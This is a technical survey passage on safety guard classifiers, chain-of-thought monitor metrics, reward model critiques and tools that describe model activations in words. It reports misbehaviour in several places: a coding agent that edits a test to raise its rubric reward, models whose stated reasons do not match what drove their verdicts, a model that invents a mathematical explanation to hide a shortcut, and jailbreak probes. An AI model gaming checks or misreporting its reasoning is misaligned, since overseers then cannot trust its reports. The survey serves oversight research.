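Some safety classifiers, often called guards, write out their reasoning before they give a label. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared guards on five sets of prompts using F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. The paper's own reasoning guard averaged 81.6 out of 100, while WildGuard, the best guard the paper classes as label-only, averaged 77.7. But the guards differ in their base models and training data, so the gap may have nothing to do with reasoning.

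Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, isolated the effect of reasoning by training the same base model in two ways on the same 127,465 examples. One version learned to write reasoning and then a label, and the other learned to write only the label. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, instead turned reasoning on and off when running a model. They tested safety classification and detecting answers that a source document does not support. The table's F1 results are from Na, and its recall results are from Chegini and colleagues.

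| Model and task | Measure | Label only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, safety | F1 | 81.42 | 81.35 |
| T5-base, safety | F1 | 80.02 | 72.97 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, safety | Recall at 1% false positives | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| QwQ-32B, safety | Recall at 1% false positives | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| QwQ-32B, unsupported answers about COVID-19 | Recall at 1% false positives | 26.6% | 70.6% |

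In Na's experiments, reasoning did not meaningfully change Llama's performance and made T5's worse. A label-only classifier with 395 million parameters outperformed both, with an F1 of 82.90, and used about a hundredth of the compute of a reasoning guard. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning generally increased accuracy, by up to 11 points in their fine-tuned models, but usually reduced recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

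They attribute the loss to overconfidence. To see how it develops, they stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the probability the model gave to "unsafe". For one harmless text, this rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. When a model gives almost every text a score near 0 or 1, its false alarms score as highly as the unsafe texts, so no threshold can separate them. At its default threshold, the fine-tuned Llama guard with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but flagged 15.3% of safe ones. For the company with a million transcripts, that would mean about 153,000 false alarms and 25,500 hours of review.

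Reasoning did help with the COVID-19 answers. The model raised few false alarms on them even at its default threshold, so a stricter limit reduced its recall only slightly. Averaging its scores with and without reasoning increased recall further, to 79.2%. Averaging keeps both advantages, but the monitor still has to generate the reasoning.

The recall figures above use the probability that the model assigns to each label. A confidence score written by the model is easier for a person to read, but it performed worse in a test by Chegini and colleagues. When they asked QwQ-32B to write its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, average recall on the safety datasets at 1% false positives was 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it. The model apparently reuses a few round numbers, which makes it impossible to set a fine threshold.

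*RealGuard* (2026) describes a guard that gives its label first and writes an explanation only on request. Its routine decisions take 27 to 57 milliseconds, about 13 to 16 times faster than GuardReasoner, a guard that always reasons first. The company above would need explanations for only the 10,089 transcripts that its monitor flags, about 1% of the total.

### Whether the reason matches what drove the verdict

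Most of these benchmarks do not score the reason. Chegini and colleagues calculate every metric from the final label, and Na's F1 figures do not account for the content of the reasoning. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) notes that most guards give only a label, and that developers of reasoning guards generally have not tested whether the explanations are faithful.

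A few researchers have checked whether the stated reasons are true. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, studied guards that judge images with text, such as memes. They used a language model to split each rationale into visual claims, and a verifier checked each claim against the image. When the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B reasoned without any special method, the images supported 73% to 81% of its claims, depending on the dataset.

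More accurate guards often gave less accurate reasons. On one dataset, the U-CoT+ method raised a larger Qwen model's accuracy from 60.5% to 72.6%, but the share of supported facts in its reasons fell from 69.1% to 59.1%. Someone comparing only the verdicts would choose the guard whose reasons were more often false. The researchers' own training method avoided this trade-off, improving factual support by about 20% while keeping accuracy similar.

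Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a guard draws the right conclusion from correctly described images. For example, it might rightly flag a meme as harmful but name the wrong target. Their attribution score averages this kind of error with two others, calling harmless content harmful and overlooking real harm. Those two occur only when the verdict is wrong, so the score partly measures verdict accuracy again.

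Another approach is to check whether the verdict follows from the reason. Wang, Chu and colleagues found guards that described a harm and then labelled the text safe, or labelled it unsafe without giving a reason that justified blocking it. F1 was lower on texts where the reasoning and verdict were less consistent with the guard's written policy, so such contradictions are a useful warning sign. Reviewers can spot them without knowing the right answer, although a reason that is consistent with the verdict may still be a post-hoc rationalization.

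*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard that lists the words that make a prompt unsafe, and a tester can mark each list right or wrong. The guard can also reconstruct written reasoning afterwards, which scores 0.83 to 0.89 in semantic similarity to its teacher model's text. This comparison is a weaker test than checking the listed words, because a false reason copied from the teacher would score just as well.

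Na tested whether the reasoning affects the verdict. Generating new reasoning for the same inputs and taking a majority vote changed only 5% of verdicts. A linear probe's confidence that a text was harmful was also about the same early in the reasoning as just before the verdict. Na concludes that the verdict is usually fixed before the guard writes its reasoning. The 5% figure alone is not strong evidence for this, because verdicts that depended on the reasoning would also rarely change if new reasoning consistently reached the same conclusion. The replacement test that Transluce describes for chains of thought would provide stronger evidence.

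This conclusion seems to conflict with Chegini and colleagues' finding that the probability of "unsafe" rose during the reasoning. But their averages include only harmless texts that the model eventually flagged, and selecting cases by their final result makes a rise more likely. Both findings could also be right, because reasoning might leave 95% of verdicts unchanged and still give enough harmless texts very high scores to severely reduce recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

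Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. For explanations that highlight important words, one measure is how much the model's score drops when a tester deletes those words. Another is how well each word's assigned importance predicts the effect of changing the input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

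Researchers can get ground truth about what caused a model's answer by adding a cause themselves. In tests of chain-of-thought monitoring, they ask a model the same question with and without a cue, such as a hint towards one answer. A monitor then reads the model's reasoning and predicts whether the cue influenced the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a metric called g-mean², which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. This metric is the monitor's adjusted recall multiplied by √(TNR₀ × TNR₁), where TNR₀ and TNR₁ are the monitor's true-negative rates without and with the cue.

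The adjustment is necessary because some answers would have matched the hint anyway. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 20% of the time without it. The hint must then account for at least two thirds of the hinted answers, but nobody can tell which ones. A monitor that flags at least two thirds of the hinted answers therefore gets full credit for recall, even if it flags the wrong ones.

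False alarms can change the result of a monitoring test. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compares hidden influences on a model with openly stated ones. In one setting, stating the influence openly raised the monitor's recall by 11 points, but g-mean² rose only from 0.486 to 0.496 because false alarms also increased. The score in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) leaves out false alarms, so a monitor that always answered yes would get a perfect 1, compared with 0 under g-mean².

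Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) assess the chain of thought itself. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, they ask a language model whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. Reasoning could meet both criteria without having produced the answer. The researchers present their method as a complement to tests with models that deliberately try to evade monitoring.

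None of these chain-of-thought metrics scores the rationale a monitor writes for its flag. *OwlSight* (2026) evaluates monitors on 32,222 queries about 15,971 reasoning records, but scores only the monitors' yes/no answers.

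## Comparisons of reward models that score, explain or fill in a rubric

A monitor that gives a wrong reason misleads whoever reads it, but a reward model's errors can do wider damage because training pushes another model towards outputs the reward model rates highly. Developers build reward models that output a score, a written critique with a verdict, or a filled-in rubric. Each type is trained on different data, which determines what mistakes training can correct.

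### How each design learns

Scalar reward models, the discriminative kind that compute a number directly, learn through the Bradley–Terry loss. With the logistic function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), the loss for a pair in which people preferred answer A to answer B is

L = −log σ(r(A) − r(B)).

If A's reward is higher by 2, the model gives A a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. If B's reward is higher by 2, A's probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the loss by raising A's reward relative to B's. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability or the loss, so a reward is only meaningful when compared with another answer's reward.

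A preference label records which answer people preferred but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal score as a weighted sum of qualities such as accuracy and politeness, with weights that depend on the request. A scalar model has to infer those weights from patterns across its training data. If most preferred answers are detailed, it may learn to reward detail even where detail is irrelevant.

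A generative reward model writes a critique c and then a verdict l. For a given request and pair of answers, the probability of producing both is

P(c, l) = P(c) · P(l | c).

Developers usually supervise only the verdict, l. The model writes several critiques of the same pair of answers, and each earns 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, then makes every word of a critique that scores above the group's average more likely. A critique that picks the right answer but praises it for a quality it lacks therefore gets the same boost as an accurate one.

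With only two possible verdicts, a flawed critique often leads to the right one by luck. Suppose 60% of critiques are sound and always lead to the right verdict, while the other 40% are flawed and no better than a coin toss. The model is then right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its right verdicts follow flawed critiques. In a maths problem with a numerical answer, flawed reasoning might succeed only 1% of the time. If 40% of the reasoning were still flawed, it would lead to less than 1% of the right answers.

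A rubric reward adds up weighted criteria, so high scores on some can make up for failing others. This is how the coding agent in the invoice example earned 0.5 after editing the test. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by marking some criteria as essential. The whole reward drops to 0 if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two of them. If "test files unchanged" were essential, the invoice answer would earn 0.

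Someone has to choose the criteria and weights in advance. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that such fixed choices suit tasks with clear rules, such as writing database queries, but not role-play or open-ended conversation, where the qualities that matter vary between requests.

### One pair of answers, judged three ways

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips. The ads should suggest playing a game in advance to relieve stress, and the user adds "count limit 100". Answer A has four slogans with hashtags but never names Tips. Answer B has three shorter slogans that name Tips but leave out the idea of playing in advance.

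Human experts preferred B. They noted that A omits the name, uses hashtags that don't suit an ad, and exceeds 100 characters, and that B lacks the "in advance" idea. The critiques in the table paraphrase real outputs from OpenAI's o3-mini and o3, but the scores and rubric weights are made up.

| Design | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | A: 0.4. B: 1.6. | B, with probability σ(1.2) = 77% |
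| Critique from o3-mini | B's heading says its ads are under 100 characters. B uses emoji and labels each option. | B |
| Critique from o3 | A breaks the limit and never names Tips. B omits "in advance" but meets the major constraints better. | B |
| Rubric | Names Tips (weight 0.3): only B. Within 100 characters (0.3): only B. Playing in advance (0.2): only A. No hashtags (0.2): only B. | B, by 0.8 to 0.2 |

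A benchmark that grades only verdicts would give all four outputs full marks, even though o3's critique matches three of the experts' four reasons and o3-mini's matches none. o3-mini accepted B's heading as evidence that B met the limit, without counting. The heading was true, but a model in training could learn to put the same heading above slogans of any length.

A program can do the rubric's counting, but somebody has to decide what it should count. Three of A's four slogans exceed 100 characters if hashtags are included. If the user meant 100 words, A meets the limit with about 65 words in total, and its score rises to 0.5. The scores also depend on which criteria are essential. If the name and the "in advance" idea were both essential, both answers would score 0 and the pair would provide no training signal.

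### Accuracy at ranking answers

Critiques can improve verdicts, but they take a lot of computation. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces BR-RM, a reward model that judges each pair of answers in two turns. In the first, it picks a few of nine possible concerns, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems. In the second, it rereads the answers in light of those problems and chooses one. The table compares BR-RM with a scalar model and a model that writes a single critique, giving the percentage of correct choices on three benchmarks and the time per pair on two H100 processors.

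| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, scalar, 70 billion parameters | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 | 0.25 |
| RM-R1, one critique, 32 billion | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 | 10.3 |
| BR-RM, two turns, 8 billion | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 | 82.6 | 9.5 |
| BR-RM, two turns, 14 billion | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | 84.2 | 15.9 |

Most of the 14-billion-parameter model's advantage over the scalar model comes from RM-Bench, where it leads by 15 points. That benchmark includes answers with deliberate errors, which a careful reader can find. On RewardBench, the scalar model is 3 points ahead. The two also have different base models and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

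A different choice of benchmarks can reverse the ranking. RRM-32B, another model that reasons before its verdict, beats INF-ORM by 81.7 to 78.8 on the three benchmarks above. But when Wang, Wang and colleagues tested both on seven other benchmarks, INF-ORM won by 71.8 to 70.1. In most of these, the labels are people's preferences, often about writing, so there may be no definite error for a critique to find.

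Judging a million pairs one after another would take the scalar model about 69 hours and the 14-billion-parameter BR-RM about 4,400 hours. Jiao and colleagues reply that the reward model can run in parallel with other work during training, and that an inaccurate reward can do more harm than a slow one.

The BR-RM paper also compares several ways of training the model. The most accurate version was rewarded only for its final choice and had to follow the two-turn layout. Without the layout requirement, the model learned to skip its reasoning and state an answer. Adding a third or fourth turn reduced accuracy, perhaps because the model started inventing subtle errors as it rechecked. The benchmarks grade only the final choice, so they would not show whether the two-turn model also invents errors.

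### From verdicts to training rewards

A reward model that ranks answers better does not necessarily train a better model. *RRC* compares scalar and generative reward models that share a base model and preference labels. The generative model ranked answers much better. *RRC* then used each as the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama model's score on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of open-ended chat, rose from 27.4% to 30.5% with the scalar model and to 31.4% with the generative model.

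The generative model had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on human-written reasons and the scalar model was not. *RRC* attributes the generative model's small gain to the way training turns its verdicts into numbers. In the usual method, the model compares each new answer with a reference answer, and the reward is the probability of the word that names the new answer. But once the critique has concluded that the new answer is better, that probability is nearly 1, whether the answer is slightly better or far better. Chegini and colleagues found a similar effect in safety guards that reason before giving a label.

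GRPO can then magnify meaningless differences. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards of 0.9990, 0.9992, 0.9994 and 0.9996 therefore have the same influence on training as four with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

Removing the critique makes the probabilities less extreme, but this raised the AlpacaEval2 score only to 32.4%. *RRC* instead keeps the critiques and counts wins. One version compares the new answers with each other and reached 36.4%, while the other compares them with a fixed set of "anchor" answers and reached 35.8%. Taking a majority vote over eight judgements of each comparison raised these scores to 37.8% and 37.5%.

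Counting wins takes a lot of computation. With eight answers, eight anchors and eight votes, a single request needs 512 critiques, while a scalar model would compute eight scores. The main experiments also don't test a scalar model whose scores are converted into ranks, so some of the gain may come from ranking itself. The model in training receives only the number of wins, not the critiques.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

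Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often generative reward models reach the right verdict with a poor critique. They compared the models' critiques with those of human annotators on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written reasons. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a small specialized model's. On maths problems, right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning, as the guessing argument predicts.

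*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases spurious correctness. In the study, Gemini 3 Pro combined the annotators' comments on each pair into a reference explanation, picked out the facts that decided the verdict, and checked whether the reward model's critique mentioned them. The table shows the HelpSteer3 results, with two retrained versions of Qwen3-14B at the end.

| Judge | Right verdicts | Share of those with a mismatched reason |
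|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | 75.9% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% |

Verdict accuracy varies by less than 5 points in this table, while the share of mismatched reasons varies fivefold. Lai and colleagues conclude that thinking before answering reduces mismatches, which holds for several model families but not for DeepSeek's. Training on verdicts alone made Qwen3-14B slightly more accurate but its reasons worse, although a version with 8 billion parameters barely changed. The difference in reasons may matter when these models are used to train others. A model trained against RRM-32B deteriorated, while one trained against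 the original Qwen3-14B kept improving.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. On the same dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is 12% in one paper and 26% in the other. Lai and colleagues check whether a critique covers the decisive facts in a reference compiled by a model, while Wang, Wang and colleagues require its main arguments to overlap sufficiently with the human critique.

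Wang, Liu and colleagues use a third measure. They split the experts' comments into separate reasons and ask each model for a fixed number of reasons, such as five. A language model then matches the two lists one to one, so a single vague statement cannot count as several matches. The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. Changing the model that did the matching hardly affected the scores.

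All three measures test agreement with a reference rather than truth. o3-mini's claim that answer B labels each of its options was true, but the experts didn't consider it important. A critique can also lose marks for finding a real flaw that the annotators missed. These measures don't show whether the critique produced the verdict, either.

### Supervising the critique

Critiques generated during training are much easier to check when there are human critiques to compare them with. Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect, then tested automatic ways to reproduce the labels. GPT-5 mini agreed with 24 of the labels when it judged the critiques directly, about as often as random guessing would. It agreed with 42 when it instead measured how well each critique's main arguments overlapped with those in a human critique. The sample is small, so the second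 method's true rate of agreement could be about 10 percentage points higher or lower, but the difference between the two methods is too large to be chance.

Their training method gives a right verdict a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the critique overlaps enough with the human one. A wrong verdict gets no reward, however good the critique. They measure overlap with F1, which penalizes extra arguments, because counting only how many of the human arguments the critique recovered encouraged reward hacking.

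Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques, so a second model learned to predict the bonus for the rest. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed did worse than using verdicts alone, apparently because the two kinds of reward conflicted. The second model has to keep learning throughout training, since otherwise it becomes less accurate as the critiques change. The full method makes each training step 17% to 26% longer.

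The critiques became more specific. They used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 after training on verdicts alone, and had more words like "incorrect" and fewer like "comprehensive". They were also more useful. When another model revised programs guided only by the critiques, 87.2% passed a coding benchmark's tests, compared with 82.3% when the critiques came from the model trained on verdicts alone.

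The gain in ranking was smaller. The paper reports that its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the critique reward. But the seven scores it lists for the full model average 63.4%, which would make the gain about 2 points instead of 3.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, found an even smaller effect when they reran this method on two other base models. On one, the method scored 66.3%, against 65.9% for verdict-only training. On the other, it scored 67.2% against 67.4%. They used less data and were testing a rival to their own method, but the effect also looks modest in the scores listed in the original paper.

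*EnGRICH* replaces the overall similarity score with a rubric for the critique itself. One model, trained on human critiques, lists the key points that a good critique of a particular pair should make. Another labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e as the numbers of each, the critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

For the Tips ads, a critique that made three of the experts' four points and omitted the fourth would score 6/7, or 0.86. If it got the fourth point wrong, it would score 6/8, or 0.75. The formula therefore penalizes a false statement more than an omission, but only if the statement concerns a listed point, so an invented complaint about spelling would not lower the score.

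This method averaged 69.2% and 70.3% on the two base models, about 3 points higher than verdict-only training. On the larger model, removing the critique score from the reward increased the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17% to 26%. When Li, Wang and colleagues froze the rubric writer after its initial training, the average fell to 66.7%, below verdict-only training, even though the critiques were still somewhat better than those produced without the critique score.

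Other researchers withhold the reward entirely when the reason is wrong. Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and the reason matches the reference, which produced the results in the last row of the table above. Since Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons for training and graded the results, part of that improvement may come from learning to produce reasons similar to Gemini's. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the verdict reward by a score for matching human reasons, which is higher when the matching reasons come first. This raised agreement with human reasons from 25% to 37%. It also improved accuracy over verdict-only training by 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench, another ranking benchmark. These stricter rules make it harder for a model to earn reward for a lucky verdict, but they also penalize correct verdicts supported by good reasons that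 are missing from the reference.

### Rubrics with checkable fields

Another approach leaves the reasoning alone and makes more of the conclusions checkable. Yu and colleagues train models to answer questions about images. Each question has its own rubric, and either a program checks each criterion or a language model judges it. If the question asks what time a clock shows, for example, a language model copies the time from the answer and a program compares it with the correct time. About 61% of the criteria in their reward model's training data are checkable in this way.

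The rubric writer must have the program check a value that appears in the answer, not a judgement presented as a fact. If a language model filled in "correctly describes the man's position: true" and a program confirmed that the field contains "true", the program would only be checking the model's opinion against itself. Yu and colleagues also hide the correct value from the model that copies values from the answer, so that it can't copy the correct value instead. They hide the image too, because the model might work out the value itself and give credit for something the answer never stated.

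The reward model is trained only on the fields that a program can compare with a label, which are the copied values and the credit awarded for each criterion. Its written reasoning is neither rewarded nor penalized, so it can still be wrong. However, a time or a set of coordinates is much harder to guess than a choice between A and B, so many multiple-choice questions are rewritten as open ones.

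After this training, the reward model agreed with the reference labels on 95.0% of criteria, up from 71.7%. It got every criterion right for 87.3% of answers. With about three criteria per answer, that figure would be roughly 85% if errors were independent, so the errors cluster only slightly. Several leading models, not people, chose the reference labels by vote, so a mistake those models share would count as correct.

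The program made no visible difference on ordinary answers, where accuracy was 95.3% without it, but it reduced errors on answers that deserved no credit. When an answer discussed the problem but never gave a final choice, the reward model wrongly awarded credit for 11.5% of criteria with the program and 15.1% without it. For answers written to deceive the reward model, the rates were 18.0% and 21.2%.

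Even with the program, deceptive answers received undeserved credit on 21.4% of the checkable criteria, compared with 13.7% of those left to judgement. An exact comparison doesn't help if the model reading the answer has copied out a value that isn't there. Developers have to test the copying as well as the comparison to make such a field reliable.

Models trained with these rubrics averaged 77.7% to 78.2% on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4% to 77.4% for models rewarded only for the final answer. The gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points are probably somewhat uncertain, because for both methods Yu and colleagues reported the saved version that scored best on those same benchmarks.

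The rubrics come from leading models and don't improve during training. Yu and colleagues suspect that the rubrics provide limited guidance on visual puzzles, where the rubric writer knows the final answer but not the steps that lead to it. A response that misreads the picture but reaches the right answer would then get full credit, because the rubric has no field for what the picture shows.

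## Laboratory tests of tools that describe a model's internal state in words

Researchers can't look up what an activation contains, so they test tools that describe activations in words by using cases where they already know part of the answer. They train a secret into a model, add a known pattern to its activations, or choose a text that determines the answer.

Some of these cases are better evidence than others. Denamganaï argues that a tool reading activations can beat a monitor reading the transcript only where the activations hold information that the transcript lacks. A secret trained into the model meets that condition, but the topic of a text does not, because a tool could recover the text from the activations and infer the topic from that text.

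### Labelled features

The features in an SAE's dictionary are directions, and the SAE approximates an activation h as a weighted sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each direction dᵢ is a list of numbers as long as the activation, fᵢ measures how active feature i is, and b is a constant. Training rewards a close approximation with few active features. Šekrst and Geld point out that nothing in this training makes the features readable.

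A person or a language model names a feature by reading the passages where the feature is most active and describing what they have in common. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) scores these labels by having a second model read only the label and predict how active the feature will be on new passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. This test can expose a bad label, but a label can still score well if it names something that merely accompanies the real cause. In the jailbreak data of Smith and colleagues, only harmless prompts contained questions, so the label "harmless request" would have predicted the activity of a question-mark feature well.

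Huang and colleagues also tested whether labels reveal a concept that the researchers know is present. For each of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, they took the activations from a paragraph about the concept and subtracted the activations from an unrelated paragraph. They read the labels of the 16 SAE features closest to the difference. These reliably included at least one label related to the concept. Real activations carry many concepts at once, so picking out the label that matters would be much harder.

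### Ranked words and phrases

The Jacobian lens needs no labelling, because its dictionary is the model's own vocabulary of tokens. It estimates how a small change to an activation would change what the model writes, now or later. A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities, with an entry for each pair of a number in the activation and a number in the final layer. The lens's developers, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average this table over a thousand prompts:

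J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer activation at the same or a later position. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token, and sorting the scores gives the list. The logit lens leaves out J_ℓ, so it works poorly in earlier layers, which encode information differently from the final layer.

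To test the lists, the developers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high on the list just before the model answered. To check whether what the list described also affected the answer, they replaced the Soccer part of the activations with an equal amount of Rugby, and the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

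However, the lens can express only a small part of a concept's representation, typically 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part alone succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping everything else, so the lens does seem to find what the model can report. But the model also uses information outside this part. When it had to continue a text that called for an adjective, it supplied one, although "adjective" never appeared in the lens's list. When it was asked which part of speech came next, "adjective" appeared in the list at three positions in the same text. A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

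Single tokens also can't express concepts that take several tokens to write. When Llama-3.1-8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, it should represent "black hole" on the way to "event horizon", but the Jacobian lens shows only "black", in eighth place. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, solve this in two steps. The model first extends words from the lens's list into phrases, with the original prompt as context. The method then runs each phrase through the model in a fixed sentence, derives a direction for it, and ranks the phrases by how well their directions match the original activation.

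Across 2,400 such prompts and five models, the Jacobian lens ranked the intended phrase in its top ten 37% of the time, and a variant called the R-lens did so 55% of the time. A method with a fixed list of 38,400 phrases did so 22% of the time, mainly because the list contained only 26% of the answers. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates, their method ranked it in the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases. Ranking the right phrase highly is thus much easier than generating it, which is why a fixed list is so limiting.

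These prompts don't show for certain which concepts the model represented, since it could reach "event horizon" without representing "black hole". Gong and colleagues therefore split 500 one-token words into pieces, such as "air" and "port", and derived a direction from each word's pieces. In at least 98% of cases, the direction's closest match among the 500 words was the original word. This confirms that the derived directions preserve meaning, but not that the model used the concept in a given prompt.

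Researchers are still improving the word lists. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that discards noisy data when averaging and shows intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

### Concept decoders with a bottleneck

With a list of words, the reader has to work out the statement. Predictive concept decoders have a language model write it, but restrict the information the model can use. An encoder compares each token's activation with 32,768 concept directions, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The language model, called the decoder, then answers a question in English from these concepts, without receiving the original activation. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its choice of concepts cannot depend on the question. A reader who doubts an answer can look up the labels of the few concepts it was based on.

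Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder on web text. The encoder turned activations from 16 tokens into concepts, which the decoder used to predict the next 16 tokens. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what a model assumes about its user.

Researchers tested the decoder on jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B by asking it variants of "What is the assistant thinking about right now?" For one jailbreak, which presents a dangerous request as part of a dream, the decoder named the dangerous action in 50% of cases, while every other method did so in less than 30%. For another, the decoder's success rate more than tripled when it received the full activations, because the bottleneck had left out information they contained.

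Huang and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy when they asked Llama for very large prime numbers and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a mathematical explanation. The decoder revealed the hint most often when it had the full activations. Traceability therefore reduced accuracy on some tasks, although the gap narrowed with more training.

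Tracing the decoder's answer to the concepts behind it does not always show whether the answer is true. When Llama refused dangerous requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 refusals, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentions legal contexts, but that label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may have been active for unrelated reasons. The decoder's account of a maths error has better support. Llama often claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of these cases. Date concepts were active in over 90% of them, and other researchers had already shown that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake.

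### Activation oracles

Activation oracles answer questions too, but without a bottleneck. To insert an activation v at a placeholder in the prompt, Karvonen and colleagues change the oracle's own activation h there, after its second layer, to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h as a vector. The scaling gives the added activation the same length as the one already there. They trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after an activation. This took only 10 hours on one H100 processor for a model with 8 billion parameters.

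In the hardest tests, oracles had to identify information that a model was withholding. In the game Taboo, a model gives hints about a secret word without stating it. Oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model followed an encoded instruction that it would not reveal. Oracles identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method, but a prompting method that needs no activations did better than the oracles. The researchers wrote two questions for each test and reported results for the one that worked better on separate validation prompts, so a user's first question might work less well.

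An oracle can answer easier questions through text inversion, by recovering the words near an activation and answering from those. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about fictional people and gave them prompts containing only a name. Oracles for open models correctly answered about 14% of questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?", up from 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The activations evidently contain some of these facts, but these oracles still get most such questions wrong.

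Bauer and colleagues try to discourage text inversion during training. They split a model's chain of thought in two and have another model write a question about the second half that would be hard to answer from the words of the first half. The oracle has to answer it using activations from the first half. They suspect that the activations often don't contain the answers to the older training questions, which could teach an oracle to guess.

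Free-text answers can also be too vague to test. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, oracles often gave unfalsifiable answers and confidently invented details when pressed for specifics. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the free-text answers in those tests were too generic to check. The testers suggested asking yes/no or multiple-choice questions, or reading the oracle's probabilities directly. These methods make the tool's answers easier to check by giving up the expressiveness that distinguishes it from a probe.

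An oracle may also draw an inference that the model it describes has not. Anthropic gives the example of a model whose internal state contains several clues about its user, but which has not concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle could put the clues together and answer "Irish". A test that graded this answer against the user's nationality would count it as a success, even though it misdescribes what the model had concluded.

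### How natural language autoencoders work

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gets its training signal from the activation itself, so it needs no question or labelled answers. It consists of two adapted copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads z without access to the original text and outputs an estimated activation ĥ.

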